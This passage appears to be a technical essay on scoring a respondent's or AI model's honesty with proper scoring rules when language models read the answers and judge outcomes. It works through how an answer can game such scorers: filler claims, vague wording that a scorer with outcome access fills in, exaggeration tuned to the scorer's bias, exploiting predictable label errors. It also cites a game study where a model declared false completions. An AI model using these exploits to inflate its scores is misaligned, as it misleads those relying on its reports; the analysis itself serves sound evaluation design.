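If the council scored every claim the adviser makes, no statement would be unlisted, but she would choose the list herself and could fill it with safe claims. Her forecast for June has an expected Brier score of 0.79. If she adds nine statements such as "The bridge crosses the river", each scoring 1, her expected average rises to 0.979.

*Core* (2024) describes how models can raise their *factual precision*, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, by adding vague, trivially true claims or by repeating and rephrasing the claims they are surest of. To address this, the paper counts only claims that are informative and distinct.

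A proper score can reward informative claims without a separate filter. The council could pay the adviser for her improvement on the prior, S(r, y) − S(b, y), and add up these payments instead of averaging them. She cannot change the second term for any given claim, so honesty remains best. Under the Brier score, her expected payment for an honest report is (p − b)². This is almost zero for "The bridge crosses the river", because the scoring model already gives that claim a probability near 1. She could still earn the payment twice by repeating an informative claim, so the scoring side would have to remove duplicates.

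### Reading silence as the prior

If the adviser says nothing about a listed claim, Wu and Hartline's method enters the prior. That is neutral for someone whose belief equals the prior. For anyone else, silence works like a report of b. Suppose the list includes the budget, the scoring model's prior is 0.1 and the adviser's belief is 0.5. Leaving out the budget costs her

(0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16

under the Brier score, four times what she would lose by exaggerating 0.7 to 0.9.

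"I don't know" carries the same penalty if the scoring model treats it as silence. One adviser may say it because she never looked at the budget, and another because she studied the accounts for a week and found the chances even. Both get the score of someone who reported 10%. To avoid the penalty, the second adviser has to write "an even chance", and she will know this only if she understands how the scoring model treats "I don't know".

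When the adviser agrees with the prior, staying silent doesn't lower her score. If both put the chance of staying within budget at only 10%, a clear warning scores no higher than leaving the subject out, so she will leave it out if writing takes any effort. The council members have never seen the prior and may assume that the budget is fine. The council could prevent this by requiring an explicit answer on every listed claim, or by publishing the priors alongside the answer.

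A reference answer can also leave out a claim. Wu and Hartline count an omitted claim as "agree", which makes sense if instructors write mostly about faults. Lu and colleagues instead give the student the score she would expect if the truth were drawn from the prior. Under the Brier score, this pulls the best report toward the prior. Suppose the prior is 0.6 and the instructor skips the claim half the time, whatever the truth. A student who is certain that the claim is true then gets the highest expected score from a reading of 0.8, halfway between her belief and the prior. Wu and Hartline's main rule avoids this problem because it gives every report the same expected score under the prior.

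### A rule that pays for effort

This rule is the *V-shaped scoring rule*. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, studied how to get the most effort out of someone who either does the work or doesn't, using scores that must stay within fixed limits. They found that the V-shaped rule does this better than a quadratic rule such as the Brier score. It distinguishes only reports above the prior, below the prior and at the prior. For a prior of at most 0.5, the scores are

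- above the prior: ½ + ½ · (y − b)/(1 − b)
- below the prior: ½ − ½ · (y − b)/(1 − b)
- at the prior: ½

and for a higher prior, true and false change places. With a prior of 0.2, the three answers in Wu and Hartline's method have these scores:

| Answer | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Expected score at belief 0.2 | Expected score at belief 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
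| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |

Someone who holds the prior expects a score of 0.5 from each of the three answers, so she gains nothing by guessing. Someone who finds out the truth and reports it expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7. Finding out the truth therefore raises her expected score by 0.2, compared with 0.16 under the Brier score. At a prior of 0.5, it raises her expected score by 0.5 under the V-shaped rule, twice as much as under the Brier score. The rule is named for the shape of a graph of the honest expected score, which is lowest at the prior and rises in a straight line on either side.

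As the last column of the table shows, an adviser who thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false expects 0.6875 from a flat "yes" and only 0.5 from silence. The rule doesn't require her to claim certainty, because a report of 0.5 is above the prior and would also earn 0.6875. The problem comes from the method, which has only three readings and can't record "an even chance" except perhaps as silence. Even at a belief of 0.21, she should expect slightly more from a flat "yes" than from silence. With the Brier score and the same three readings, she should expect more from silence until her belief reached 0.6.

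Wu and Hartline rule out this case by assuming that a respondent either knows whether a claim is true or still holds the prior, and Lu and colleagues call this the *know-it-or-not* assumption. They support it by observing that the reviews in their data either take a clear side on a claim or contain no information about it.

That is evidence about what students write, which may differ from what they believe. A student who is 60% sure that a base case is wrong and writes "the base case is wrong" looks the same as one who has checked it. The instructions for reading reviews also make hedged answers harder to see, because they tell the model to choose a side even if a review supports it only partially, and to avoid "neither" whenever possible. Students who know that a V-shaped rule will score them also have a reason to write flat statements. The assumption may be tolerable for homework, where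 a student who does the work can often settle whether a step is right. It is much less plausible for forecasts, since nobody knows in April whether the bridge will open in June.

### How the permitted answers change the claims people see

A study using a text-adventure game suggests how much the choice of permitted answers can matter. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had the language model GLM-5.2 search a small world for a target. The model could end the game by giving a verdict on its search, which at first had to be either "complete" or "unreachable". Bronder later added a third verdict, "incomplete", and ran the same four game worlds again, ten times each.

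In the two-verdict version, 38 of 40 games ended in one of the two strong claims. In the three-verdict version, 7 of 40 did, and 28 ended in "incomplete". The remaining games ran out of moves. All the "complete" verdicts, 22 in the first version and 7 in the second, were false, because the game stopped automatically whenever the player completed the quest. So someone who saw only the first version might have concluded that this model makes confident false claims more than half the time.

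The size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Bronder tested one player model in one constructed world. A second language model translated the player's messages into moves and verdicts, and its instructions changed along with the list. The first instructions were to use "unreachable" for anything other than "complete", and the second were to choose the weaker claim when a message was ambiguous. The two sets of games also ran at different times, so changes in the hosted models could have contributed. "Incomplete" could never be marked wrong, so the player may have chosen it because it was safe rather than because it matched its belief.

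Bronder also tried adding a sentence to tell the player that only finding and fixing the target completes the quest, and that declaring it complete does not. In matched games, false verdicts fell from 18 of 59 to 0 of 58, partly because the player gave a verdict in only 10 of the games with the added sentence, compared with 43 without it. Still, it seems worth telling an answering model which answers the scoring model can recognize and what silence counts as.

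### What a respondent without information can earn

Wu and Hartline prove that if a respondent has no information beyond the prior, nothing she writes can have a higher expected score than silence, even if the scoring model misinterprets her text.

The proof needs only the definition of a proper rule. Suppose that, given everything the respondent knows, the chance that the claim is true is b. She submits some text, and the scoring model turns it into a reading r. The reading may be absurd, and it may differ each time the model sees the text. As long as the model has no access to the truth when it reads, the chance that the claim is true is still b whatever the reading turns out to be. Her expected score for a given reading is therefore

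b · S(r, 1) + (1 − b) · S(r, 0)

Because the rule is proper, this cannot exceed b · S(b, 1) + (1 − b) · S(b, 0), the expected score for silence. The bound holds for every possible reading, so it also holds for their average. Summing over the claims on a list gives the same result for the whole answer, even if the claims are related.

A student who has not read the homework therefore cannot expect to gain from boilerplate praise, invented criticism or a request for a higher grade, no matter how the scoring model misreads them. This limit does not apply to a direct judge, whose grades Xu and colleagues raised with empty filler.

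The guarantee does not cover informed respondents. A scoring model that read every answer as the prior would satisfy it, yet would give an expert no higher a score than someone who had never heard of the bridge. Wu and Hartline have a separate theorem for misread answers from informed respondents, which requires that the scoring model not reverse the answers' meaning too often.

The prior also has to be accurate. Suppose it is 0.75 because the instructor found the base case correct in six of eight proofs, but a lazy student knows from past years that about nine in ten are correct. Under the V-shaped rule, she can write "the base case is correct" in every review without reading any homework and expect 0.6 per claim, compared with 0.5 for silence. She counts as informed under the theorem because her estimate is better than the prior, but she has learned nothing about the homework in front of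 her. With only six to eight pieces of homework per assignment in Lu and colleagues' data, errors of this size in the prior must be common.

The method also has a smaller leak in how it calculates the prior. Lu and colleagues' procedure includes the homework under review in the frequency, so the prior is slightly higher when the claim is true of that homework. For example, with seven pieces of homework, if the claim is true of one of the six not under review, the prior is 2/7 when the claim is also true of the seventh and 1/7 when it is not. A student who puts the chance that it is true of the seventh at 1/6 expects about 0.514 from a flat "yes" under the V-shaped rule, compared with 0.5 for silence. Calculating the prior from the other six alone removes this advantage.

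### Vague answers that the scoring model completes

The proof also assumed that the scoring model has no access to the truth when it reads the answer. Wu and Hartline's prompts do not meet this condition, because the model that reads a student's review also sees the instructor's review of the same homework. The model could use the instructor's review to decide what a vague student review means.

Suppose the adviser believes there is a 50% chance that the bridge will open on time. If she writes "50%", her Brier penalty is 0.25 whether or not it does. She could instead write "The opening date will reflect the progress made this spring", which tells the council nothing. If the scoring model has access to the outcome, it might interpret that sentence as a probability of 0.9 if the bridge opened on time and 0.1 if it did not. Her penalty would then be 0.01 in either case, giving her a score of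 0.99 instead of 0.75.

Silence can be rewarded in the same way if the scoring model bases its prior on information about this bridge instead of on how often similar bridges open on time. Rewarding only improvement on the prior would not help, because silence would then score zero and "50%" would score −0.24, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The omission would not hurt a reader who had the same information as the scoring model, but the council asked the adviser because it did not have that information.

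Language models do fill gaps in this way when they mark answers. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a formal logic solution that concluded from two facts that a system was "controlled", but left out the rule connecting them to the conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, while the language models serving as judges accepted it, apparently because they had supplied the missing rule themselves. In 34.6% of the wrongly credited criteria collected by Mahmoud and colleagues, the marking model treated something absent or unstated as if it were there.

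Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, measured the effect using 1,000 answers from training that had received credit. They had GPT-5.5 remove everything needed to meet a particular criterion while leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the original answer, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed general statements and kept the required content, the two models gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. So for GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content lowered the rate of credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing general statements. These models were marking criteria as met or not met, and the experiment did not involve a proper scoring rule. But a scoring model that credits missing content would also assign it a probability.

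Fan and Yoon's remedy includes a less knowledgeable reader, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, which answers multiple-choice questions using only the answer under evaluation. They first discarded every question the small model could answer without seeing any such text, so its correct responses must come mostly from the text or from luck. They also limited the credit for each criterion by a separate judgment of whether the answer contains the required content. Training with the full method gave accuracy 6 to 20 percentage points higher on a set of medical research questions than training with an ordinary judge. That method also revised the rubrics during training, so this result does not show how much the small reader contributed. A weak reader may also misunderstand a subtle answer that the council would follow easily.

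For forecasts, the council can have the scoring model read the answers and fix its priors before anyone knows the outcome, so the June result can't affect how it reads the answers in April. A vague answer can still score better than an honest one if the scoring model is a better forecaster than the adviser. Suppose the scoring model would give the bridge a probability of 0.8 in half of such cases and 0.2 in the other half, and these probabilities are accurate. If it fills in a vague answer with its own forecast, the expected penalty is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for an honest "50%".

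## Turning words into probabilities

Even a clear answer has to be converted into a probability. The scoring model might turn "The bridge will probably open by the end of June" into 0.7, 0.8 or some other number, so the adviser does best by choosing the wording that the model converts to the number closest to her belief. How much that wording differs from plain English depends on how language models interpret words like "probably".

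### What models take the words to mean

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 language models what probability they associate with each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each answered ten times per expression on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper compared their answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

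The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and their values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were very close to people's. For the expressions in between, the models' values tended to be higher. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people, so the models' values are about 5 points higher per word. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", they are between 1 and 2 points higher per word. Differences this small hardly matter under the Brier score, which changes very little near the honest report.

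"Possible" is the clearest exception. The models put it at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People are also split, with some taking the word to mean close to zero and others close to 50. Suppose the adviser gives staying within budget a probability of 0.37 and writes that it is "possible". A scoring model that reads the word as 0.51 will worsen her expected score by about 0.02. The council members may also disagree about what the word means, so she would do better to avoid it.

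Asking the models to explain their readings made each one more consistent with itself on most expressions but increased the differences between models. It also led two small models to make strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano once read "impossible" as 90, and gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had started estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Under the logarithmic score, a reading of 0.01 on a claim that comes true scores −4.6, compared with −0.05 for a reading of 0.95, so an occasional error like this could outweigh many good readings.

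Petridis and colleagues also ran a *round-trip test*. They gave each model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that expressed it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for the number. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers. Each model made 150 round trips. A model that always answered 50 in the second query would have an average error of about 25 points.

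| Model | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Part of the error comes from having few phrases to choose from. GPT-5.4's phrases converted back to only nine different numbers, which would cause an average error of nearly 3 points even if it used them with perfect consistency. Four of the smallest models did worse than always answering 50, so the choice of scoring model matters a great deal if the council wants to use a cheaper one.

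A low round-trip error shows that a model is self-consistent. A model that swapped "probably" and "perhaps" both when writing and when reading would pass the test, but no council member would understand it. The test also doesn't cover the common case where one model writes the answer and another reads it. These experiments used words on their own, so they don't show what happens when a word is attached to a claim.

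### What models mean when they write the words

An answering model's own use of probability words may differ from the way people understand them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human values for 115 expressions, each averaged over about 336 ratings. They then had language models answer quiz and mathematics questions and say in words how sure they were. For each model, the researchers fitted a number to every expression so that the numbers predicted, as well as possible, which answers were correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, some of the results were these:

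| Expression | Fitted value for GPT-4o | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| "I think" | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| "almost certain" | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| "very likely" | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| "likely" | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The fitted values are probably not probabilities. The lowest is exactly 0, the highest is exactly 1, and every value in between is a multiple of 1/31, rounded to three decimal places. Two-decimal numbers spanning a range of 0.31 would produce this pattern if they were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In that case, the order of the expressions is still correct, but the gaps between them are about a third as wide as the fitted values suggest, and the gap between "very likely" and "almost certain" shrinks from 0.32 to 0.10.

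Oddly, GPT-4o was less reliable by this measure when it wrote "very likely" than when it wrote "I think". On a set of school mathematics problems, the human values did worse than guessing. They rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more confidently worded than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 41% of the time. With the fitted values, this rose to about 60%.

Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that models attach different meanings to the words, but overconfidence would produce the same result. A model could mean what people mean by "very likely", assign its answers a probability of 0.85, and be wrong about most of them. The data show only whether answers were correct, so they cannot be used to distinguish unusual word meanings from miscalibrated beliefs. This matters to an auditor because an answer that follows from a miscalibrated belief can still be honest.

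### Readings that lean toward the scoring model's own opinion

The scoring model usually has its own estimate of whether the claim is true. If it estimates that the bridge is likely to be late, it may convert the adviser's "probably" into a lower probability than she meant. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, and knew of no earlier study of it.

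They started with statements that nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". For 14 expressions like "likely", they asked 94 people and ten language models how probable the speaker thought the statement was. With no facts to draw on, seven of the ten models matched the human consensus better than a typical individual did. Averaged over the expressions, Gemini's readings were 4.1 points from the human mean and GPT-4's were 4.6, compared with 8.9 for individual people.

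The researchers then used 60 statements based on easy trivia questions, half of them true and half false. The speaker used the same words in both halves, so a reader who considers only the speaker should give the same numbers for both. The six best models gave numbers that were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false, while the difference for people was much smaller. The gap depended heavily on the word. It was 49.5 points for "possible", but close to 5.7 points in most models for "uncertain".

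Nine of the ten models had gaps of 5.9 to 17.3 points on a larger set of 400 science statements. A gap also remained when the researchers used a model's whole spread of possible answers instead of the most probable one, at 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

All these models are now at least two years old. Petridis and colleagues tested much newer ones, but their tests included no statements that a model could agree or disagree with, so we can't tell from their results whether the shift has shrunk.

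A simple formula shows what such a shift does to the adviser's best answer. Suppose the scoring model mixes what she states with its own prior:

reading = 0.8 × stated + 0.2 × prior

Here "stated" is the probability that her wording would convey to a reader with no opinion. The weight of 0.2 is only an illustration. If a model were certain of every trivia answer, a gap of 7 points would correspond to a weight of 0.07, and ChatGPT's gap of 27.9 to a weight of 0.28, so 0.2 is toward the upper end of what Belem and colleagues measured. For an adviser with a belief of 0.7, the formula gives:

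| Scoring model's prior | Reading if she states 0.7 | What she must state to get a reading of 0.7 | Highest reading she can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Her best statement is p + (p − b)/4, which exaggerates her distance from the scoring model's prior by a quarter. She has to state a higher probability than she believes when the prior is below her belief, and a lower one when it is above. Two advisers with the same belief could then write "very likely" and "more likely than not" about similar bridges, only because the scoring model had a different prior for each bridge. The council would think the advisers disagreed.

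The last column matters most to an adviser who has information that the scoring model lacks. If the prior is 0.1 and she is certain that the bridge will open on time, the model reads the strongest available wording as 0.82, and she receives a penalty of 0.032. Her penalty for silence would be far larger, at 0.81. But she cannot avoid the smaller penalty by choosing different words, and it applies to exactly the answers that would teach the council the most.

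The scoring model's reading is meant to record what the adviser stated, so that the rule can reward or penalize her for it. The model should therefore not mix in other information about the bridge, even though a sensible listener who wanted the best estimate of when it will open would combine her statement with what he already knows. If the council wants a combined forecast, it can compute one afterwards.

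The adviser can exploit the formula only if she can predict the scoring model's prior. Under the Brier score, only the prior she expects on average matters. If she can't tell which way the scoring model leans, and expects its prior to equal her own belief on average, she does best by stating what she believes. This may keep a human adviser honest if she answers only once, but it is a weaker safeguard for an AI model in training, because thousands of scored answers can reveal which kinds of claims the scoring model tends to doubt.

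### What random misreading costs

A scoring model may also give different readings of the same sentence on different occasions. This lowers the score in the same way that disagreement among users widens the gap between the adviser's belief and what they understand. If the readings have mean m and variance v, and the errors have nothing to do with whether the claim is true, her expected Brier score is

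1 − p(1 − p) − (p − m)² − v

Random misreading therefore adds its full variance to her expected loss, even when the readings are right on average. Suppose the scoring model reads "possible" as 0.5 half the time and as 0.2 the other half, and always reads "an even chance" as 0.5. An adviser who believes the probability is 0.36 would lose 0.0226 on average by writing "possible", even though its average reading of 0.35 is very close to her belief. She would lose only 0.0196 by writing "an even chance", although that reading is always 0.14 too high.

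The phrase with the most predictable reading can thus score better than the most accurate one. In experiments by Petridis and colleagues, the phrases with the most predictable readings were "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". A noisy scoring model would somewhat reward an answering model for using these three, and the council would receive less precise answers than the answering model could have given.

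The formula changes if the errors depend on the truth. The expected score then gains twice the covariance between the reading and the outcome, which is positive when readings tend to be higher for claims that turn out true. In the earlier example of an adviser who evades the question with "The opening date will reflect the progress made this spring", the variance of the readings of 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.16, but the covariance term raises it by 0.40. Vague answers can therefore gain from a scoring model that has access to the outcome, although ordinary noise always lowers their expected score.

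### How much misreading a proper score can survive

Lu and colleagues state a theorem that seems to make most misreadings harmless. Under it, the score is still proper if the scoring model misreads any given text with a probability below one half. The theorem keeps the know-it-or-not assumption and assumes that the model reads the reference answer without error. They credit the result to Wu and Hartline and give no proof. The June 2024 version of *ElicitationGPT* contains proofs for a scoring model that makes no mistakes and for a respondent with no information. Wu (2025) devotes a section of *Trustworthy AI* to the method's guarantees.

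To test the statement, suppose the prior is 0.5 and the council uses the V-shaped rule. On a true claim, this rule gives 1 for a reading of "yes", 0 for "no" and 0.5 for silence. The adviser is certain the claim is true. She can write "yes", or she can write something noncommittal that a careful reader would treat as silence.

| Text | How the scoring model reads it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
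| "Yes" | "yes" 60% of the time, "no" 40% | 0.6 |
| A noncommittal remark | silence 60% of the time, "yes" 40% | 0.7 |

The scoring model misreads each text 40% of the time, which satisfies the theorem's condition. Yet the evasive answer has the higher expected score, so the score is not proper. Any proof of the theorem must therefore assume more than an error rate below one half. The example is consistent with Wu and Hartline's result about uninformed respondents, because someone who has only the prior would expect a score of 0.5 from either text, the same as from silence. The adviser gains from the evasive text because she knows that a stray "yes" will be correct.

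For the V-shaped rule, we can state the missing condition exactly. A text affects the expected score only through its net chance of a "yes", which is the probability that the scoring model reads it as "yes" minus the probability that it reads it as "no". An adviser who is certain that the claim is true expects a score of ½ + ½ × (net chance). The score is proper if no text has a higher net chance than an honest "yes" or a lower one than an honest "no". The example violates this condition because the noncommittal remark has a net chance of 0.4, while the honest "yes" has 0.2.

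The condition holds if the scoring model's only mistake is to swap "yes" and "no" less than half the time. Lu and colleagues may have intended this, since they call such a scoring model "non-inverting", but their formula counts every kind of misreading. Their instruction to avoid "neither" also makes the condition harder to meet, because it makes the model more likely to find an opinion in a text that has none.

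Under other proper rules, far fewer mistakes can make an honest answer score worse than silence, even if the scoring model never misreads silence. Under the Brier score with a prior of 0.5, silence scores 0.75. A certain "yes" that the scoring model reverses 30% of the time has an expected score of only 0.70, so the adviser should keep quiet. If the prior is 0.2 and she is certain that the claim is false, silence scores 0.96, and she should say "no" only if the scoring model reverses it less than 4% of the time. In general, the reversal rate must be below (y − b)², where y is the truth and b is the prior. The scoring model must therefore be almost perfectly accurate for an honest answer that mostly confirms the prior to score better than silence, but it can make more mistakes when the answer contradicts the prior.

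Accuracy alone is not enough to check the condition. In the example, the scoring model is 60% accurate on both texts, and only the direction of its errors reveals the problem. An auditor would have to collect clear and evasive texts separately and count how often the scoring model reads each kind as "yes", "no" or silence.

### Repairing the reading

Some repairs change only the scoring model's side, so the adviser can keep writing as she likes. The simplest is to average several readings. With k independent readings, the variance falls from v to v/k. The averaging has to happen before the rule is applied, because if the council scores each reading and then averages the scores, the adviser's expected loss stays at the full v. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the readings share. If nineteen models put "possible" at 51 on average, the averaged reading would still be 14 points from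 the human mean, and models that share an opinion about the claim will tend to shift the reading in the same direction.

The council could try to remove the effect of those shared opinions by hiding the claim, replacing "the bridge will open by the end of June" with "X will happen" before the scoring model sees the sentence. Belem and colleagues' results on statements that nobody could check suggest that this would work, since models with no opinion about a statement interpret probability words much as people do. But Belem and colleagues also note that people interpret the same word differently depending on how serious the event is and who is speaking. A model that sees only "X" cannot make these adjustments. It also cannot use an answer such as "two of the piers failed inspection", which bears on the opening date but contains no probability word.

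The masking can also fail if a language model paraphrases the answer first. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two short passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable", and asked for headlines. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. The model's opinion of each claim had changed the wording before any probability was assigned, so a masking step should copy the adviser's exact words.

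The scoring side could also correct the readings afterward. The result depends on the target, and one option is how people understand the expressions. Belem and colleagues obtained 188 ratings per expression from their 94 participants, and a council could collect similar ratings from its own members. This would bring the scoring model's readings closer to those of the people who use the answers, but the ratings would have to be collected again for new expressions and new readers.

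Duan and colleagues instead give each expression the value that best predicts whether the answer is right. This is useful for judging how far to trust a model's answers. The method needed several hundred labeled answers. Its score for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones rose from about 0.52 with 100 labeled answers to 0.60 with 500. The values carried over only partly from one model to another.

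However, correcting toward outcomes has a serious flaw as a way of scoring honesty. Suppose an answering model writes "very likely" whenever it gives a claim a probability of 0.36, and 36% of those claims come true. The correction will set the probability for "very likely" to 0.36, and the model will receive the best score available to it. The score therefore gives it no reason to change its wording, even though every council member who reads "very likely" will expect a probability closer to 0.85.

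If the council knows the scoring model's prior and its weight, it can undo the blend by subtracting 0.2 × prior from the reading and dividing by 0.8. The division also increases the variance of random errors by 56%. For an adviser who states her belief honestly, the correction is worth making only if her belief and the prior differ by more than 3.75 times the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 0.1, they must differ by more than 0.375. Averaging several readings first would lower this threshold.

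The remaining repairs change how the adviser writes. The council could publish a glossary that assigns a fixed number to each permitted expression. A program could then look up the number, so the reading would not vary between occasions or depend on any opinion about the claim. This loses little precision. With only five evenly spaced values, an adviser whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 loses 0.0033 on average, far less than the 0.0225 that the unpredictable reading of "possible" adds in the example above. Petridis and colleagues report that people interpret "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" consistently enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work, but a glossary should probably leave out "possible".

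A glossary works less well on free text. The method of Duan and colleagues averages the values when an answer contains several expressions, so "I think it is very likely" combines 0.63 and 0.853 into 0.74. An adviser who adds "I think" out of politeness would therefore lower the probability by 11 percentage points. The council would also have to decide how to treat phrases missing from the glossary, such as "unless the steel is late".

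Asking for numbers removes most of these difficulties. If the adviser writes "70%", a few lines of ordinary code can copy the number, and she has no dictionary to learn. But she has to know which claim each number belongs to, which means showing her the claim list or asking her to attach a number to every claim she makes. People also generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, according to earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite.

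The larger problem is that the score no longer covers the rest of the answer. An adviser can write "70%, though I would be astonished if it slipped past June". The program copies 0.7 and the rule rewards her for it, but the mayor remembers that she would be astonished. To catch this, the council needs someone to read the prose with the number removed and say what probability it conveys. A large gap between that reading and the number would show that the adviser had given the mayor a different probability from the one that was scored.

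## Deciding what turned out to be true

Even if the adviser writes "70%" and a program copies the number correctly, someone still has to label the claim true or false after June, and her score depends on that label. A council engineer who visits the bridge will rarely get the label wrong. A language model that searches the news for reports of the opening may get it wrong more often, and the adviser's best answer then depends on the mistakes she expects the model to make.

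### A proper rule elicits the probability of the label

Let y be the truth, as before, and let z be the label, which is 1 if the scoring side marks the claim true and 0 if it marks the claim false. Let e1 be the share of true claims that the scoring side marks false, and e0 the share of false claims that it marks true. An adviser with belief p then expects a "true" label with probability

q = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0

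The scoring rule uses the label z, not the truth y, so q replaces p in her expected score, and q is her best report under any strictly proper rule. If the scoring side labels 20% of true claims false and 20% of false claims true, and her belief p is 0.7, then q is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

| Belief | Best report, 20% errors in both directions | Best report, 20% of false claims marked true and no other errors |
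|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If errors in judging outcomes are equally likely in both directions, the adviser gets the best expected score by sounding less sure than she is. If the errors go in only one direction, she does best by sounding more optimistic or more pessimistic than she is, depending on the direction. With a 20% error rate in both directions, reporting her true belief worsens her expected Brier score by 0.08² = 0.0064 if that belief is 0.7, and by 0.2² = 0.04 if she is certain.

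A council that knows the error rates could work back from 0.62 to 0.7 only if it also knows that she allowed for the errors. If she reported 0.62 because she believes it, the same calculation gives the council the wrong number.

The zero-one score, which gives the adviser a point if the label matches her answer of "true" or "false", is less sensitive to labeling errors. If 20% of true claims and 20% of false claims are mislabeled, she should still give the answer she thinks more likely. But this can change when errors are more common in one direction. If the scorer labels 40% of false claims "true" and makes no other mistakes, an adviser who thinks a claim has a 0.2 probability of being true expects a "true" label with probability 0.52, so she should answer "true".

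### Correcting for known error rates

If the council knows e0 and e1, it can make honesty the best policy again by replacing the label with

z′ = (z − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1)

When the claim is true, z is 1 − e1 on average, so z′ is 1 on average. When the claim is false, z is e0 on average, so z′ is 0 on average. With 20% errors in both directions, a "true" label becomes 4/3 and a "false" label becomes −1/3. Neither is a possible truth value, but the Brier formula still works. The adviser's expected score is

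1 − (p − r)² − Var(z′)

where Var(z′) is the variance of the corrected label. Her report does not affect the variance, so she does best by reporting p.

For other proper rules, the council can apply the correction to the score by paying z′ · S(r, 1) + (1 − z′) · S(r, 0). The expected payment equals the expected original score with perfect labels. Under the Brier score, an honest report of 0.7 earns 1.043 if the label is "true" and 0.377 if it is "false". The label is "true" with probability 0.62, so her expected payment is 0.79, the same as it would be with perfect labels.

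*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) gives the general definition behind this method, which borrows from research on training machine-learning models with noisy labels. A surrogate scoring rule scores a report against an unreliable label. On average, it must rank reports in the same order as a strictly proper rule that uses the truth.

The correction makes scores noisier. In the earlier example, "perhaps" scored clearly better than "probably" after about 84 claims. With 20% errors and the correction, that would take about 262. As e0 + e1 approaches 1, the label carries less information about the truth, and the number of claims needed grows without limit.

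The council also has to find out the error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project where people forecast whether published findings would replicate. The project used surrogate scoring for questions that would never be resolved. According to the paper, the difficulty is finding a substitute for the truth with known error rates. The project estimated the substitute and its error rates from all the participants' forecasts. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) also describes this approach, which needs no truth labels. A council that has labels could ask an expert to check a random sample of them.

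### Errors that the answering model can predict

The correction assumes that errors are equally likely for every claim of the same truth value. Suppose the claim is a popular falsehood, such as a rumor about why the old bridge closed, and the scoring model marks it true 95% of the time whether or not it is true. An adviser who has read the engineers' report gives the rumor a probability of 0.02. She maximizes her expected Brier score by reporting 0.95, which gives her about 0.95, while honestly reporting 0.02 gives her only 0.09.

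The correction makes this worse. If the council has estimated error rates of 20% in both directions across all claims, the corrected label for the rumor averages (0.95 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.25, so the adviser's best report is 1, the highest allowed.

The correction can also distort reports on claims that are labeled perfectly. Suppose half the claims have no label errors and the other half have 40% errors in both directions, for an average of 20%. If the adviser's belief is 0.7 and she knows which half a claim belongs to, her best report under the correction is 0.83 for a clean claim and 0.57 for a noisy one. If she cannot tell them apart, the two distortions cancel and she should report 0.7. So the correction allows error rates to vary between claims, but it requires that the answering model have no information, beyond whether the claim is true, that would help it predict an error.

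Average accuracy isn't enough to tell whether this condition holds. Suppose the scoring side labels 95% of claims correctly and the adviser knows the truth about all of them. If the errors are random, honest reporting lowers her expected score by 0.0025 points per claim. If instead the only errors are on every twentieth claim, a popular falsehood that the scoring side always marks true, honesty lowers her score by a full point on that claim and by nothing on the other nineteen. Her average loss is then 0.05 points per claim, 20 times as much at the same accuracy.

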